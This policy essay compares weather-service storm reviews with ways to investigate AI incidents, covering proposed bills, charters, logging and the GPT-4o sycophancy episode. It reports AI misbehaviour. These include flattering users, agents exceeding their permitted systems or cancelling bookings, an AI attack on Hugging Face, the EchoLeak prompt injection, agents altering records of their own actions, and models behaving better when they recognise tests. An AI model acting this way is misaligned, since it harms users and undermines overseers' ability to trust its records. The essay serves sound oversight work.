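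Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the bill in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, arguing that the public knew about that summer's incidents only through the companies' disclosures. (This Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit, and is not the journalist who covered the Sandy review.) Their argument is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems and announced it five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, whereas Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for months, so the victims could not expose them.

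The bill has other weaknesses. States could no longer impose their own incident-reporting rules on frontier developers, and the sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws they want to displace. Developers would gain a single deadline, but states could not add a duty to investigate. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the rules might not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing. Members of the public, including employees, could report incidents confidentially, but the sponsors' summary mentions no protection for an employee whose company finds out.

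In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A limited search found no later vote on HB9925.

Two narrower bills also deal with reporting. Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the commerce secretary (Office of Rep. Moran, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*). Senator Mark Warner's bill, announced in July, would set up a voluntary reporting system (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). The railways' experience suggests that few companies might use it. The search found no sign that either bill had passed.

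### Proposals for an AI investigation board

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal body, modeled on the NTSB, to investigate serious AI incidents. According to Common Dreams, its staff could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. An investigation would begin only after a clearly defined trigger and would be limited to that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take the lead so that a company did not face several inquiries into the same facts. A search for this report found no bill that would create such a body.

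Companies would reasonably object that a full public docket could show other people how to repeat an attack or reveal how a developer trains its models. The board would therefore have to withhold more than the NTSB does, but unlike METR it could decide for itself what to leave out. The party system would also be harder to run, because few people outside the leading developers understand their most advanced models, and an expert from a competitor might learn valuable secrets or benefit from a harsh verdict.

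Deciding what should trigger an investigation may be the hardest problem. If Congress had copied the harm thresholds in the state laws, the board would have had no clear authority to investigate the July attack. If any unexpected behaviour by an agent were enough, the board could receive thousands of cases. The NTSB avoids this problem on the roads by choosing which crashes to investigate. An AI board could do the same if companies had to report enough for it to choose well.

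A state could arrange investigations on a smaller scale without waiting for Congress. Utah lets some AI companies test products under relaxed rules, and Michelle Sipics of the Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme, has proposed that officials, developers and industry experts jointly investigate any resulting harm. Participating companies would sign a pledge to publish the findings, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* The state would have some leverage because the companies want the exemptions. But the plan covers only companies that apply for them, and a developer testing a powerful model internally would have no reason to join.

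## Which features of the weather model would work for AI incidents?

An AI company could adopt most of the weather service's rules without waiting for a law. The main drawbacks would be the staff time, legal risk and embarrassment. A limited search found no company that has tried the full set, so the case for each rule is based on how it has worked for the weather service and on what went wrong in recent AI reviews.

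### Triggers and a charter

When a product fails, the managers who decide whether to investigate may be the ones a report would criticise. They will find it harder to let the matter drop if the company has already listed the events that start a review. The weather service's list leaves managers plenty of discretion, so a developer should choose events that are easier to recognise:

- A user, relative or doctor links a death or hospital stay to the model's behaviour.
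- The company withdraws a model or update because of how it behaved.
- An agent goes beyond the systems it had permission to use, even if nobody suffers harm.
- An outsider reports a serious fault that the company's monitors missed.

A deployer can be more specific. A hospital might review every case in which its transcription tool put invented text into a patient's record.

The main drawback is the number of cases. Sidhu and colleagues point out that automated monitors already generate many alerts that people have to check by hand, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would set off the first trigger often. Most cases should therefore get a two-hour debriefing. The company could save full assessments for failures that affected many people or that nobody can explain. If managers decline a full assessment, they should sign a written explanation.

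A written charter also keeps a review's questions from shrinking once the answers become uncomfortable. A developer should publish the charter when the review starts and list any later changes with the reasons. Half a page could be enough for a small deployer. Publishing a charter commits the company to awkward questions before its lawyers know the answers, but it also helps readers judge the result. METR and Redwood's investigators listed the seven questions for their OpenAI review and the subjects they had agreed to leave out, so readers could see that nobody from outside had examined the managers' decisions.

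### Outsiders and a social scientist

Insiders know how a model works, but they also have colleagues and careers to protect. The leader of a developer's review should come from a team that did not train, test or approve the model, and at least two members with full votes should come from outside the company. The law that keeps most outsiders from voting on weather service teams does not cover a private company's own review, so an AI developer could easily let them vote.

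The team also needs someone who studies how people behave, because a model can work as its engineers intended and still harm its users. In autumn 2024, OpenAI worked with such researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may use chatbots more, but an engineer reading error logs would be unlikely to notice the pattern.

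A hospital could borrow a clinician from another department and a patient-safety specialist from another hospital. A small firm might find only one outsider, perhaps through its trade association. Outsiders need fees, confidentiality agreements and time to learn the system. They may also need computing power. The computing power for the team at OpenAI was worth about 20 times the budget of the weather service's blizzard review.

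### A deadline of 60 days

The weather service's 180-day timeline for reviews would be too long for AI. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year to May 2025, roughly one every ten weeks. At that rate, a 180-day review would come out two or three updates later, when some of its advice might no longer apply.

Sixty days is a reasonable limit for a developer. METR and Redwood's team published within 44 days of the end of the attack, even with two return visits. A deployer with a simpler case could aim for 30. Neither should wait until then to report an urgent finding. If the team learns in its first week that a model is giving dangerous medical advice, it should tell the engineers that day, and the company should warn deployers as soon as it has confirmed the problem.

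A short deadline will leave some questions unanswered. The team should still publish on time and list those questions, because an extended review can easily take as long as the Ida assessment, which took 17 months. Sidhu and colleagues suggest a useful format for reporting incidents to authorities. It links initial, follow-up and final reports, and the writer marks each answer as known, estimated or unknown. This would also let a review team correct an early estimate without appearing to have hidden something.

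### Who controls the text

Lawyers and press officers can weaken a report without changing any facts, for instance by moving the worst finding to an appendix. The weather service guards against this by requiring the team leader's consent to every change. An AI developer should copy that rule. The developer could still remove personal data, security details and trade secrets, but it should mark each removal and give the reason. The outside members should confirm that the reason is true.

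The weather service's rules do not cover a senior official who refuses to sign. A company could also avoid this gap by committing to publish on the final day unless its board objects in writing and makes the objection public.

Companies will probably resist this rule more than any of the weather service's others, because a report they can't soften may help somebody sue them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes how fear of liability can lead organisations to bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and finds signs that this has already happened in cyber insurance. The law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, but a company's own report has no such protection. A developer facing a wrongful-death claim may decide that the legal risk is too great. A deployer's contract with the developer may also restrict what it can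 publish, so the deployer should check the terms before an incident occurs.

### Blame and credit

Reports should attribute failures to the organisation, as weather assessments do. Other companies learn more from "The release process had no test for flattery" than from the name of the employee who forgot to write one. At a firm with six staff, leaving out the name will not hide who it was, so the owner should promise in writing not to punish honest reporting.

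This rule can protect senior people who behaved badly. If the team finds signs that somebody lied to a regulator, it should pass the evidence to a separate inquiry appointed by the company's board. Cruise's case warranted such an inquiry.

Teams should also record what went well, and they can praise people by name, as the weather service does. When OpenAI saw that the April update was flattering users, it changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night to reduce the harm, then took about 24 hours to restore the earlier version without disrupting the service. Other developers could benefit from learning how it did that. A deployer might credit a receptionist who noticed that a transcript included a drug the doctor had never mentioned. Praise is easy to give and can turn a report into publicity, so it should meet the same standard of evidence as criticism.

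### A public register of recommendations

The weather service tracks its recommendations in an internal database, so the public usually can't find out what happened to them. AI companies should make one substantial change to the model by keeping this record public. For each recommendation, it should show who is responsible, when the work is due, whether it is finished and, if the company has closed the recommendation, why.

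These entries are invented, but they show how the register would work after a chatbot failure:

| Recommendation | Owner | Due | Status | Reason and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every update for flattery before release | Head of model testing | 30 June | Done | Results published with the next two updates |
| Let expert testers delay a release | Head of product | 31 July | Replaced | Testers can now demand a meeting with the safety team. The company thought a veto would delay urgent fixes. |
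| Survey users about dependence every three months | Head of research | 30 September | Declined | Cost. The company will survey users once a year. |

All three items are closed, but only the first was closed the way the reviewers wanted. A reader may accept the reason given for the second but not the one for the third, and a journalist can ask the head of research about it.

OpenAI's reviews show the need for a register. In its May 2025 account, the company promised six kinds of change, including an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users would try some updates early. Anyone who wants to know what happened to those promises has to search through later announcements. Three months later, Georgetown Law compared the company's statements with its actions, but had to work from public information. The UK AI Security Institute publicly reviewed its own promises within two months, which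 shows that a better way is practical.

Companies could manipulate a register by writing easy recommendations or marking weak work as done. To prevent this, the outside members of the team should check the entries after six months and again after a year. A public note about an unfixed security hole could help an attacker, so the company could list such items only by number and due date, and add the details after the repair.

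The more serious objection to publishing the list is that a claimant's lawyer can use an unfinished entry as evidence that the company knew about a fault and did not fix it. However, a court may also be able to order the company to hand over an internal list. Publishing adds some legal risk, but it also gives managers a reason to finish the work before anyone else gets hurt.

A deployer could keep its register in a spreadsheet on its website, including its requests to the developer and the dates of the replies. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has suggested linking incident reports to public registries of AI systems. If a registry also carried recommendations, a hospital choosing a transcription tool could look up the tool's past failures and see which remained unfixed. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, also proposed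 keeping records on systems before anything goes wrong, which would help investigators trace a fault through earlier versions.

### Finding the cause

A review needs a method for working out why a system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the possible causes into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent. They include its training data, the feedback and methods used in training, its standing instructions (the "system prompt"), and the surrounding software that connects the model to its tools.
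- **Contextual factors** come from the particular job. The request may have been vague, a tool may have failed, or a web page may have contained false information or hidden commands.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in handling the task. The agent may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose a bad plan or carry out a good plan badly. The term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

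The groups can overlap, and investigators don't have to settle every borderline case. They mainly need to find the points where someone could have prevented the failure.

EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, shows how this works. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, would reveal private information without its user doing anything. The malicious email was a contextual factor, and the surrounding software's failure to filter it out was a system factor. The cognitive error is less clear. Copilot may have mistaken the attacker's commands for the user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Those two errors would need different repairs, but outsiders cannot tell which occurred because the relevant logs are private.

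Investigators would need three kinds of evidence to settle such questions:

| Evidence | What to keep | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, standing instructions, material the agent read, its written reasoning and actions, and the results of safety filters, all with times | Whether the agent missed something, misread it or followed planted commands |
| System documents | The exact model version and settings, training methods and data, test results, and a dated list of changes | Whether a recent change caused the fault, and how to recreate it |
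| Tool information | Each tool's version and permissions, what the agent tried to do with it, any errors, and the state of the tool before and after | Whether the tool failed or the agent had more access than it needed |

The list of changes is easy to neglect but can be very useful. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change in Grok's standing instructions. An investigator who had only the conversations might spend days looking for a fault in the training data, but with a dated list of changes they could check the company's explanation in minutes.

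Much of this evidence will be lost unless somebody acts quickly. When *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* appeared in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic let approved business customers choose to have nothing stored, except where the law required it. An AI team that started five weeks after the event, as the weather service's blizzard team did, could find that the default logs had been deleted.

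Each trigger should therefore also stop the deletion of relevant records. Developers and deployers should routinely keep logs for longer when an agent can spend money or give financial advice, because mistakes there can be costly. They should also save a copy of any web page the agent read, since the page may change before investigators see it.

Storing logs for longer increases the risk to privacy. Sidhu and colleagues warn that people can sometimes recover identities from records that a company believed it had made anonymous. A sensible compromise is to keep full logs under tight control, give them to investigators on request, and publish only redacted extracts.

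The framework has two limits. First, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so investigators should compare it with what the agent did. Second, none of the three groups is devoted to management decisions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* fills some of that gap with questions about whether the deployer ignored warnings from testing, used the system for something it wasn't designed to do, or let staff rely on it too much. Without these questions, a review could explain the model's mistake but miss why customers were exposed to it.

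### What the field still lacks

Even a company that adopted all of this would struggle to compare its findings with anyone else's. Sidhu and colleagues identify unsolved problems at every stage, from defining an incident to learning from many of them. The AI industry has no standard way to rank incidents by urgency, and nobody has settled whether a first report should explain the cause or just help officials decide what to investigate.

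Responsibility is also unclear when the signs of a failure are spread across a developer, a cloud provider and several deployers. A survey of 11 developers' public safety policies found that about half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. OpenAI's policy mentioned a response plan but gave no operational details. Only Microsoft and Nvidia explicitly described ways to trace or monitor their technology after other companies had built on it. The companies may do more in private than these policies describe, but deployers can't plan to get help through a process they don't know about.

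Even dates can be ambiguous. The European Commission's reporting template includes a incident's end date but does not define "ended", so a company could give the day it fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. That ambiguity affects what a review of GPT-4o would cover. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days and restored a version from late March. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was one of them.

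### A charter for the GPT-4o review

OpenAI's board could have signed a charter like this one on 29 April 2025, the day after the company began withdrawing the update. The charter is hypothetical, and some of its questions benefit from hindsight.

**Trigger.** The company withdrew an update because of the model's behaviour.

**Period.** From the preparation of the late-March update until the review ends.

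**Questions.**

1. Which changes in training made the model flatter users, and how much did each contribute?
2. What did testers notice before the release, and whom did they tell?
3. Who approved the release, and how did they weigh testers' doubts against signs that users liked the model and came back more often?
4. Why was there no test for sycophancy?
5. Was the restored version safe enough, and how did the company decide?
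6. Did either version harm users, and if so, how many and how badly?
7. What did the company tell users about the change, and what did they understand?
8. What went well?

**Members.** The team's leader is a senior employee who had no part in training, testing or releasing GPT-4o. Two other employees are experts in training and user data. Three outsiders have full votes: a psychiatrist, a social scientist who studies chatbot users and an AI safety researcher. None of the outsiders has a financial interest in OpenAI or a competitor.

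**Access.** The team may run both versions and any rejected candidates. It may read test results, lists of training changes and internal messages about the releases, and it may interview any employee. Starting today, the company will stop deleting relevant conversations, and it will give the team a sample of them with names removed.

The team will not decide on discipline or legal liability. It will refer suspected misconduct to the board. The report will list any subject the company later places off limits.

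The team will publish early findings by 13 May and its final report by 28 June. If it finds an urgent danger, it will tell the head of safety the same day.

The leader controls the text of the published report. The company may remove personal data, security details and trade secrets, but must mark and explain each removal. A public register of recommendations will open when the report is published, and the outside members will check it after six and twelve months.

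### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI published its first account on the day this charter would have taken effect, and its fuller one three days later. Together they answered some of the questions well:

| Question | What OpenAI said | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training | A new reward based on users' ratings, combined with other changes, probably weakened the main restraint on flattery | How much each change contributed |
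| 2. Testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | What they wrote, and who read it |
| 3. Approval | The company released the update because users who tried it liked it | Who decided, and how much return visits counted |
| 4. Missing test | Research on related problems had not yet become part of the release process | Why not |
| 5. Restored version | It gave "more balanced" responses | Whether it was also too sycophantic |
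| 6. Harm | This behaviour could raise concerns about mental health | Whether anyone came to harm |
| 7. Communication | The company did not announce the update proactively, and its release notes said too little | What users understood |
| 8. Successes | It described the quick change to the instructions and the withdrawal | Which earlier safeguards worked |

The New York Times later supplied some of the missing answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some anonymously. Four said users who tried the April version were more likely to return to it daily. Three said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss its sycophancy.

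That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement about hands-on testing. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem informally and never entered it in the test results. In that case, the company had a different fault to repair, since its testers had recognised the danger but the release process had not recorded their warning. A review team with access to the messages could probably have found out whether this happened in an afternoon.

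The fifth question was perhaps the most urgent, because its answer affected people who were still using ChatGPT. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI restored the March version because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. That choice may have been defensible, but users who read that the company had gone back to a more balanced model had no way to know that its chief executive had reservations about that version too.

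Harm is much harder to establish. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporters did not attribute all these cases to the April update, which was available for only a few days. Later that year, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. But some of them would have been ill anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how many people the chatbot harmed.

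A review team could have come closer by comparing conversations from before, during and after the update, and having the psychiatrist judge a sample without knowing the dates. If signs of delusion became more common during the update and then declined, that would be fairly good evidence that the update had an effect. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so the team would have had to use stored records before the company deleted them.

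### A short version for a small deployer

Suppose a travel agency with 12 employees uses an AI agent to answer customers and change their bookings. One weekend, the agent cancels nine holidays that nobody asked it to cancel. The agency can see its own logs but knows almost nothing about the model. Its charter could be this short:

- **Trigger:** The agent changed a booking without the customer's permission.
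- **Questions:** What did customers ask for, and what did the agent do? Did our instructions or the access we gave it contribute? Had the model changed? Who lost money, and have we repaid them?
- **Members:** The owner, an employee who did not set up the agent, and a technician from another firm.
- **Our evidence:** Customers' messages, our instructions to the agent, its actions and permissions, and the bookings before and after.
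- **Requests to the developer:** The exact model version, recent changes, filter logs, any stored reasoning, and similar complaints from other customers. We will ask on the first day for the developer to preserve these records and reply within ten days.
- **Exclusions:** Staff discipline, and parts of the model that only the developer can examine.
- **Deadline:** 30 days, whether or not the developer has replied.
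- **Publication:** A letter to every affected customer and a public summary without their names. We will list our recommendations and any unanswered requests online.

The agency can also run its own simple test. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that insurers separate a model's faults from a deployer's by running the same prompts through the underlying model without the deployer's software. Because the model's answers may vary, the technician could give the underlying model each customer's message 20 times and ask what the customer wants. If the model often reads "Can I move my trip?" as a request to cancel, the fault probably lies with the developer. If it interprets the question correctly, the agency should look first at its own instructions and booking software.

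This test isn't conclusive, because the bare model is doing a simpler task and the developer may have changed it since the weekend. But it should take only a day or two, and it gives the agency something specific to ask about.

The developer may ignore the request, because a customer with 12 employees has little influence after a failure. The agency would do better to secure a right to these records when it signs the contract. Developers could reduce the work for everyone by offering a standard request form. If several deployers then reported the same fault, the developer should start its own review.

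## Where does the comparison with weather agencies break down?

The National Weather Service wrote its review rules for a public body that predicts dangers it did not create and can check its predictions against what happened. Very little of this is true of a company that develops AI. Some of the differences are good reasons not to copy the agency, while others only change what an AI company should copy.

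### Forecasters do not make the storm

A forecaster can fail to see a storm or fail to tell people about it, but doesn't cause it. A developer trains the model, chooses its safeguards and decides when to release it, so an honest review may have to conclude that the company should not have released the product. Admitting that is much more expensive than admitting that a flood watch was confusing. It could also help someone sue the company, whereas a family that loses its house to a tornado can't sue anyone for causing it. A sceptic could reasonably say that these risks make it unrealistic to expect a developer to be as candid as a weather service.

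But the weather service does make some of the things it reviews. Its review teams criticised a rule it wrote, which left New Jersey without a hurricane warning during Sandy, and software it ran, which kept the New Orleans office from sending flood warnings during Ida. An AI company can examine its own warnings and procedures in the same way, including why medical centres used tools built on Whisper despite OpenAI's advice. The comparison is also closer for deployers, such as a hospital that buys a transcription tool, because they did not train the model, although the hospital did choose to use it on patients.

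The comparison is weakest for the decision to build or release a model. Weather service staff told Bewley and colleagues that they did not score themselves on deaths and economic losses, partly because they had limited control over those outcomes. NOAA added that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, and that requiring every home to have a storm shelter was outside the weather service's mission. These points are fair for tornadoes, but a developer that made them about its own model would be ignoring the most effective remedy, changing or withdrawing the model.

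For that part of a review, the NTSB's investigation of Uber's test car is a better guide than a service assessment, because the investigators asked how the company had designed the car and supervised its drivers. Congress could reduce the legal risk that remains by keeping safety reviews out of lawsuits for damages, as it did for the NTSB, but injured people would then lose a useful source of evidence.

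### Public records and trade secrets

The public can use the Freedom of Information Act to request the documents behind a service assessment, but the Act does not cover private companies. A journalist who wants a developer's test results therefore depends on a leak or a lawsuit. The developer can also claim, sometimes correctly, that its training methods are trade secrets.

However, a company can keep information secret from the public and still share it with investigators. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes giving a government agency the power to examine a company's systems and documents after a serious incident. The agency could test the model extensively, look at some of its internal workings and read the relevant technical results. It could then require every developer with a similar weakness to fix it. Ortega, of the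 AI safety organisation Apollo Research, bases the plan on American practice in aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous organisms.

The plan covers only national security threats from models already in public use. It would not cover a chatbot that flattered vulnerable users. It would also exclude the unreleased model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face, unless lawmakers extended it to models that companies use internally, which Ortega thinks is possible.

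Even with such a law, outsiders would find it harder to check a review of an AI failure than a review of a storm. Much of the evidence about a storm is public from the start, because forecasters issue their warnings to everyone and private companies can watch the same weather. Mike Smith could criticise the agency's handling of Sandy four days after landfall without seeing any internal documents. Almost nobody outside OpenAI knew what its testers had thought of the April update to GPT-4o until the company chose to describe it.

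### One miss among thousands of warnings

The weather service also knows how often its warnings fail. Its staff survey the damage after a storm to confirm whether a tornado occurred, and the agency compares the results with its warnings. It reports three scores each year. Bewley and colleagues give the current goals and the agency's record from the 2011 to 2022 fiscal years:

| Score | How the agency calculates it | Goal | Record |
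|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | The average share of a tornado's minutes on the ground that a warning covered | At least 72% | Consistently missed |
| Lead time | The average notice for each minute of a tornado, counting zero where there was no warning | At least 13 minutes | Consistently missed |
| False alarm ratio | The share of warnings that no tornado followed | No more than 71% | Met in 9 of 12 years |

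Graham (2026), in a presentation for the weather service, reports 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025. If the agency exactly met its goal for false alarms that year, about 2,140 of those warnings were false alarms. Someone reviewing one of them therefore knows that false alarms are common and that the agency tolerates them in order to miss fewer tornadoes. Reviewers can also compare a late warning with the usual lead time. The figures from Bewley and colleagues imply that the official lead time has averaged about eight minutes since 2017, so a warning that gave five minutes was below average but not a severe failure.

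Rates can also show the harm a remedy does. After the tornadoes of spring 2011, including the one in Joplin, forecasters seem to have become more reluctant to issue warnings. False alarms became slightly less common, but more tornadoes struck without a warning and people had less time to take shelter. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause and took this explanation from *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018), which tracked the scores from 1986 to 2016. The Joplin team had found that warnings were losing credibility, so anyone who read only its report might have welcomed the drop in false alarms.

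Reviewers can learn little from one failure without a denominator, the number of chances there were to fail. For example, two hospitals might use different AI transcription tools and each find one transcript that includes a drug the doctor never mentioned. If the first hospital had checked 50 transcripts against the recordings and the second had checked 5,000, the error rates in these samples would be 2% and 0.02%, but nobody could see this hundredfold difference from the two incident reports. One error in 50 gives only a rough estimate, because the true rate could plausibly be well under 1% or as high as 10%. If the hospitals had checked no recordings and learned of the errors from patients' complaints, they could not have calculated a rate at all.

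An AI developer can count its chatbot's conversations but usually can't tell how many ended in harm, because the harm happens where the developer can't see it. Reporters may find dozens of people who were harmed, but they don't know how many similar conversations ended well.

### What AI incident databases can count

Public databases seem an obvious place to look for the missing numbers, and Sidhu and colleagues describe how three of them collect cases. The OECD's monitor searches reputable news media for reports of harm. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, a similar collection, accept reports from the public, and the AI Incident Database uses a leaderboard to encourage more submissions.

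These methods favour failures that somebody noticed, connected with AI and thought worth reporting. A robotaxi crash in San Francisco will probably be included, but a job applicant rejected by a faulty screening tool may never learn that software was involved. Sidhu and colleagues point out that developers and deployers can also miss harm spread thinly across many people, in which case nobody will hear of it unless those people report it themselves.

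The number of entries in a list of AI failures depends on journalists' interest and volunteers' effort as well as on how often AI fails. If entries doubled in a year, AI might have become more dangerous, more people might have used it, or reporters might have paid more attention. Even a complete list would not show whether AI had become more dangerous, because it would leave out the uses that went well.

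Researchers also cannot easily count recorded failures by cause. The AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes because reasonable people may classify the same event differently, but nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole collection.

The databases are more useful for finding precedents. A hospital that discovers an AI system has invented a drug name can look for earlier cases and see what other people missed. Researchers have also used incident records to identify harms that developers had not expected.

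A defender of the comparison could reply that weather records are biased too. The Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025) explains that nobody knows whether tornadoes have become more common in the United States or people now report more of them. Detection has improved, the population has grown and almost everyone carries a camera. Experts also estimate a tornado's strength from the damage it does, so they have little evidence of how strong a tornado was if it crossed only empty fields.

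The official scores also have faults. Since the 2008 fiscal year, the weather service has publicly described lead time as the time between the warning and the tornado, but has calculated it as an average over the tornado's whole life. In December 2022, forecasters in the Dallas area issued a warning seven minutes after a tornado touched down. The lead time was zero by the public definition but 2.65 minutes by the official method, because people further along the path did get some notice. Both figures are useful, but Bewley and colleagues concluded that reporting the average under the public definition had overstated the agency's performance.

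The average lead time also understates how well the agency warns of the strongest tornadoes, because weaker ones make up 97% of the total. For the strongest, which cause most deaths, the agency has met its 13-minute goal since 2008.

So a known rate can mislead, but outsiders could find these faults because the agency keeps a record of each tornado and warning. Bewley and colleagues recalculated the scores from those records. Sidhu and colleagues describe no comparable records of harm from AI.

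Developers can create some denominators by testing. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated exercises produced an attack rate for Claude Mythos 5, and reviewers can learn more from that rate than from the July incident alone. But the rate measures behaviour in a test, so it cannot show how often the model would harm anyone in ordinary use.

Ortega's definition of an incident offers another way to compare a prediction with an outcome. Before releasing a model, a developer would list the specific claims behind its judgment that the model is safe. One might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training find and exploit software flaws in realistic conditions. Any event that weakened one of these claims would count as an incident, even if it did no harm. Such a claim resembles a forecast because the developer commits to it in advance and reviewers can check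 it later. But the developer writes the claims, and vague ones will be hard to contradict.

Some failures justify action even when the failure rate is unknown. If an agent breaks into a real company's servers, the developer knows that the safeguards can fail and should improve them without waiting for a second case. But reviewers cannot judge from one incident whether a model is safer than its predecessor, or whether the new safeguards have worked.

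### A record the system can change

An AI agent may be able to change the record of its own actions, as Wijk and colleagues found at OpenAI, whereas a tornado can't alter the radar images of itself. Reviewers are most likely to catch clumsy alterations and would miss a perfect one, so a transcript that shows no sign of tampering may still have been altered.

Wijk and colleagues found only crude tests in the case they investigated, and no attempts of middling quality. They sensibly argue that agents who went on to erase evidence successfully would probably have made some middling attempts too. The lack of such attempts makes large-scale tampering unlikely but does not rule it out. This argument will be weaker for more capable models, which may need fewer failed attempts before they succeed.

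People also destroy records, so investigators of fraud or hacking compare records from different organisations. Reviewers of AI failures can do the same, because a company that an agent attacked will have its own logs. Developers should also keep a copy of each transcript where their agents cannot reach it, and a review should identify any conclusion that depends on the transcript alone.

Reviewers may also have too much evidence to read themselves, so they have to rely on another AI system's reading of it, including any errors. Wijk and colleagues found it difficult even to spot-check such readings, because short extracts made little sense without the surrounding text.

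Forecasters can compare a computer model's predictions with the weather that follows, but AI reviewers who use software to read transcripts may not know how often it misreads them. Relying on software does not discredit a review, since forecasters also depend on software that they cannot check line by line. Reviewers could estimate the error rate by reading a random sample of transcripts themselves, then publish it beside their findings. This would take time, but readers could then judge how far to trust the software's reading of the other transcripts.

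### Models change faster than the weather

Weather advice goes out of date slowly because next year's tornadoes will behave much like last year's. A forecaster can still learn from an old assessment. The National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* lists a tornado lead time goal of 13 minutes for the 2005 fiscal year, the same as today's goal. The agency had planned to raise the goal to 15 minutes by 2008, the year it changed how it calculates the score.

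AI models change much faster. Ortega notes that OpenAI rated GPT-4o in 2024 as a low risk for misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Within seven months, it had rated a newer system, Deep Research, as a medium risk. If reviewers had spent 180 days on a failure of GPT-4o, they might have published their findings just as users were moving to one rated as riskier.

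A shorter deadline solves part of this problem. Many of the old findings will also still apply, because the new model usually comes from the same company, with much the same staff, training methods and release process. Findings about management can stay relevant especially long. For example, the Sandy team's criticism of the weather service's websites still applied when Ida struck.

Advice about one model version's quirks goes out of date quickly, so reviewers should examine those quirks first and take more time to study how the company makes decisions.

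### Where AI reviewers have an advantage

AI reviewers can sometimes rerun a model under changed conditions, as the UK institute did with Mythos 5, but weather agencies cannot repeat a flood. Reviewers who repeat the run many times can also measure how often the failure occurs, which they could not learn from the original incident.

This works only while reviewers can still use the model, which the outside investigators at OpenAI could not. A developer could keep a secure copy of any model involved in a serious incident and let reviewers test it with safeguards in place, but a model that has already broken out of one test environment may be dangerous to run in another.

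A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in normal use. Reviewers can make the simulation more realistic, but a good result may still mean only that the model behaves well when a situation looks like a test. A bad result is more informative, because a model that misbehaves even when the situation looks like a test probably has a real fault.

Reviewers can give a newer version of a chatbot the same messages a distressed user sent and see whether it answers more carefully. But they can't rerun the user's reaction, so they can't find out whether a more careful answer would have kept that user out of hospital.

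The other advantage is that one correction can reach every user of a hosted AI service. The weather service has to change the habits of 122 local forecast offices, and a recommendation that works in one office may do little in another. Bewley and colleagues found that tornado scores varied considerably between offices, even where tornadoes were about equally common, and they could not identify the reason.

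However, a bad change to an AI service spreads just as widely as a good one, as OpenAI's flattering update did. A correction doesn't reach anyone who runs a downloaded copy of the model, or deployers who have stayed on an older version. It may not reach users of a rival's model with the same fault, which is why Ortega wants the government agency to be able to impose fixes on every relevant developer.

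A correction also doesn't undo earlier mistakes. If a developer repairs its transcription tool today, last month's patient records will still contain the drugs the tool invented. Somebody at each hospital has to do the slow work of finding those records and telling the doctors who relied on them.

### When the reviews stop

Self-review is a problem for both weather agencies and AI companies because the organisation can stop doing it. The weather service appears to have held no national assessment of any storm since Ida, although its rules provide for such assessments.

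Work like this can lapse without anyone deciding to end it. In 2017, Congress ordered NOAA to create a programme to improve tornado warnings, and NOAA submitted a plan two years later. Bewley and colleagues found that by August 2024, six of the ten tasks planned for the first five years were still incomplete. NOAA told them that it needed a full-time employee to plan the work in detail and keep it on course, but had no funding for the post. Reviews at an AI company could lapse for the same reason. If the person who organises them leaves and everyone else is busy with the next release, a failure that deserved a full assessment might get only a two-hour discussion.

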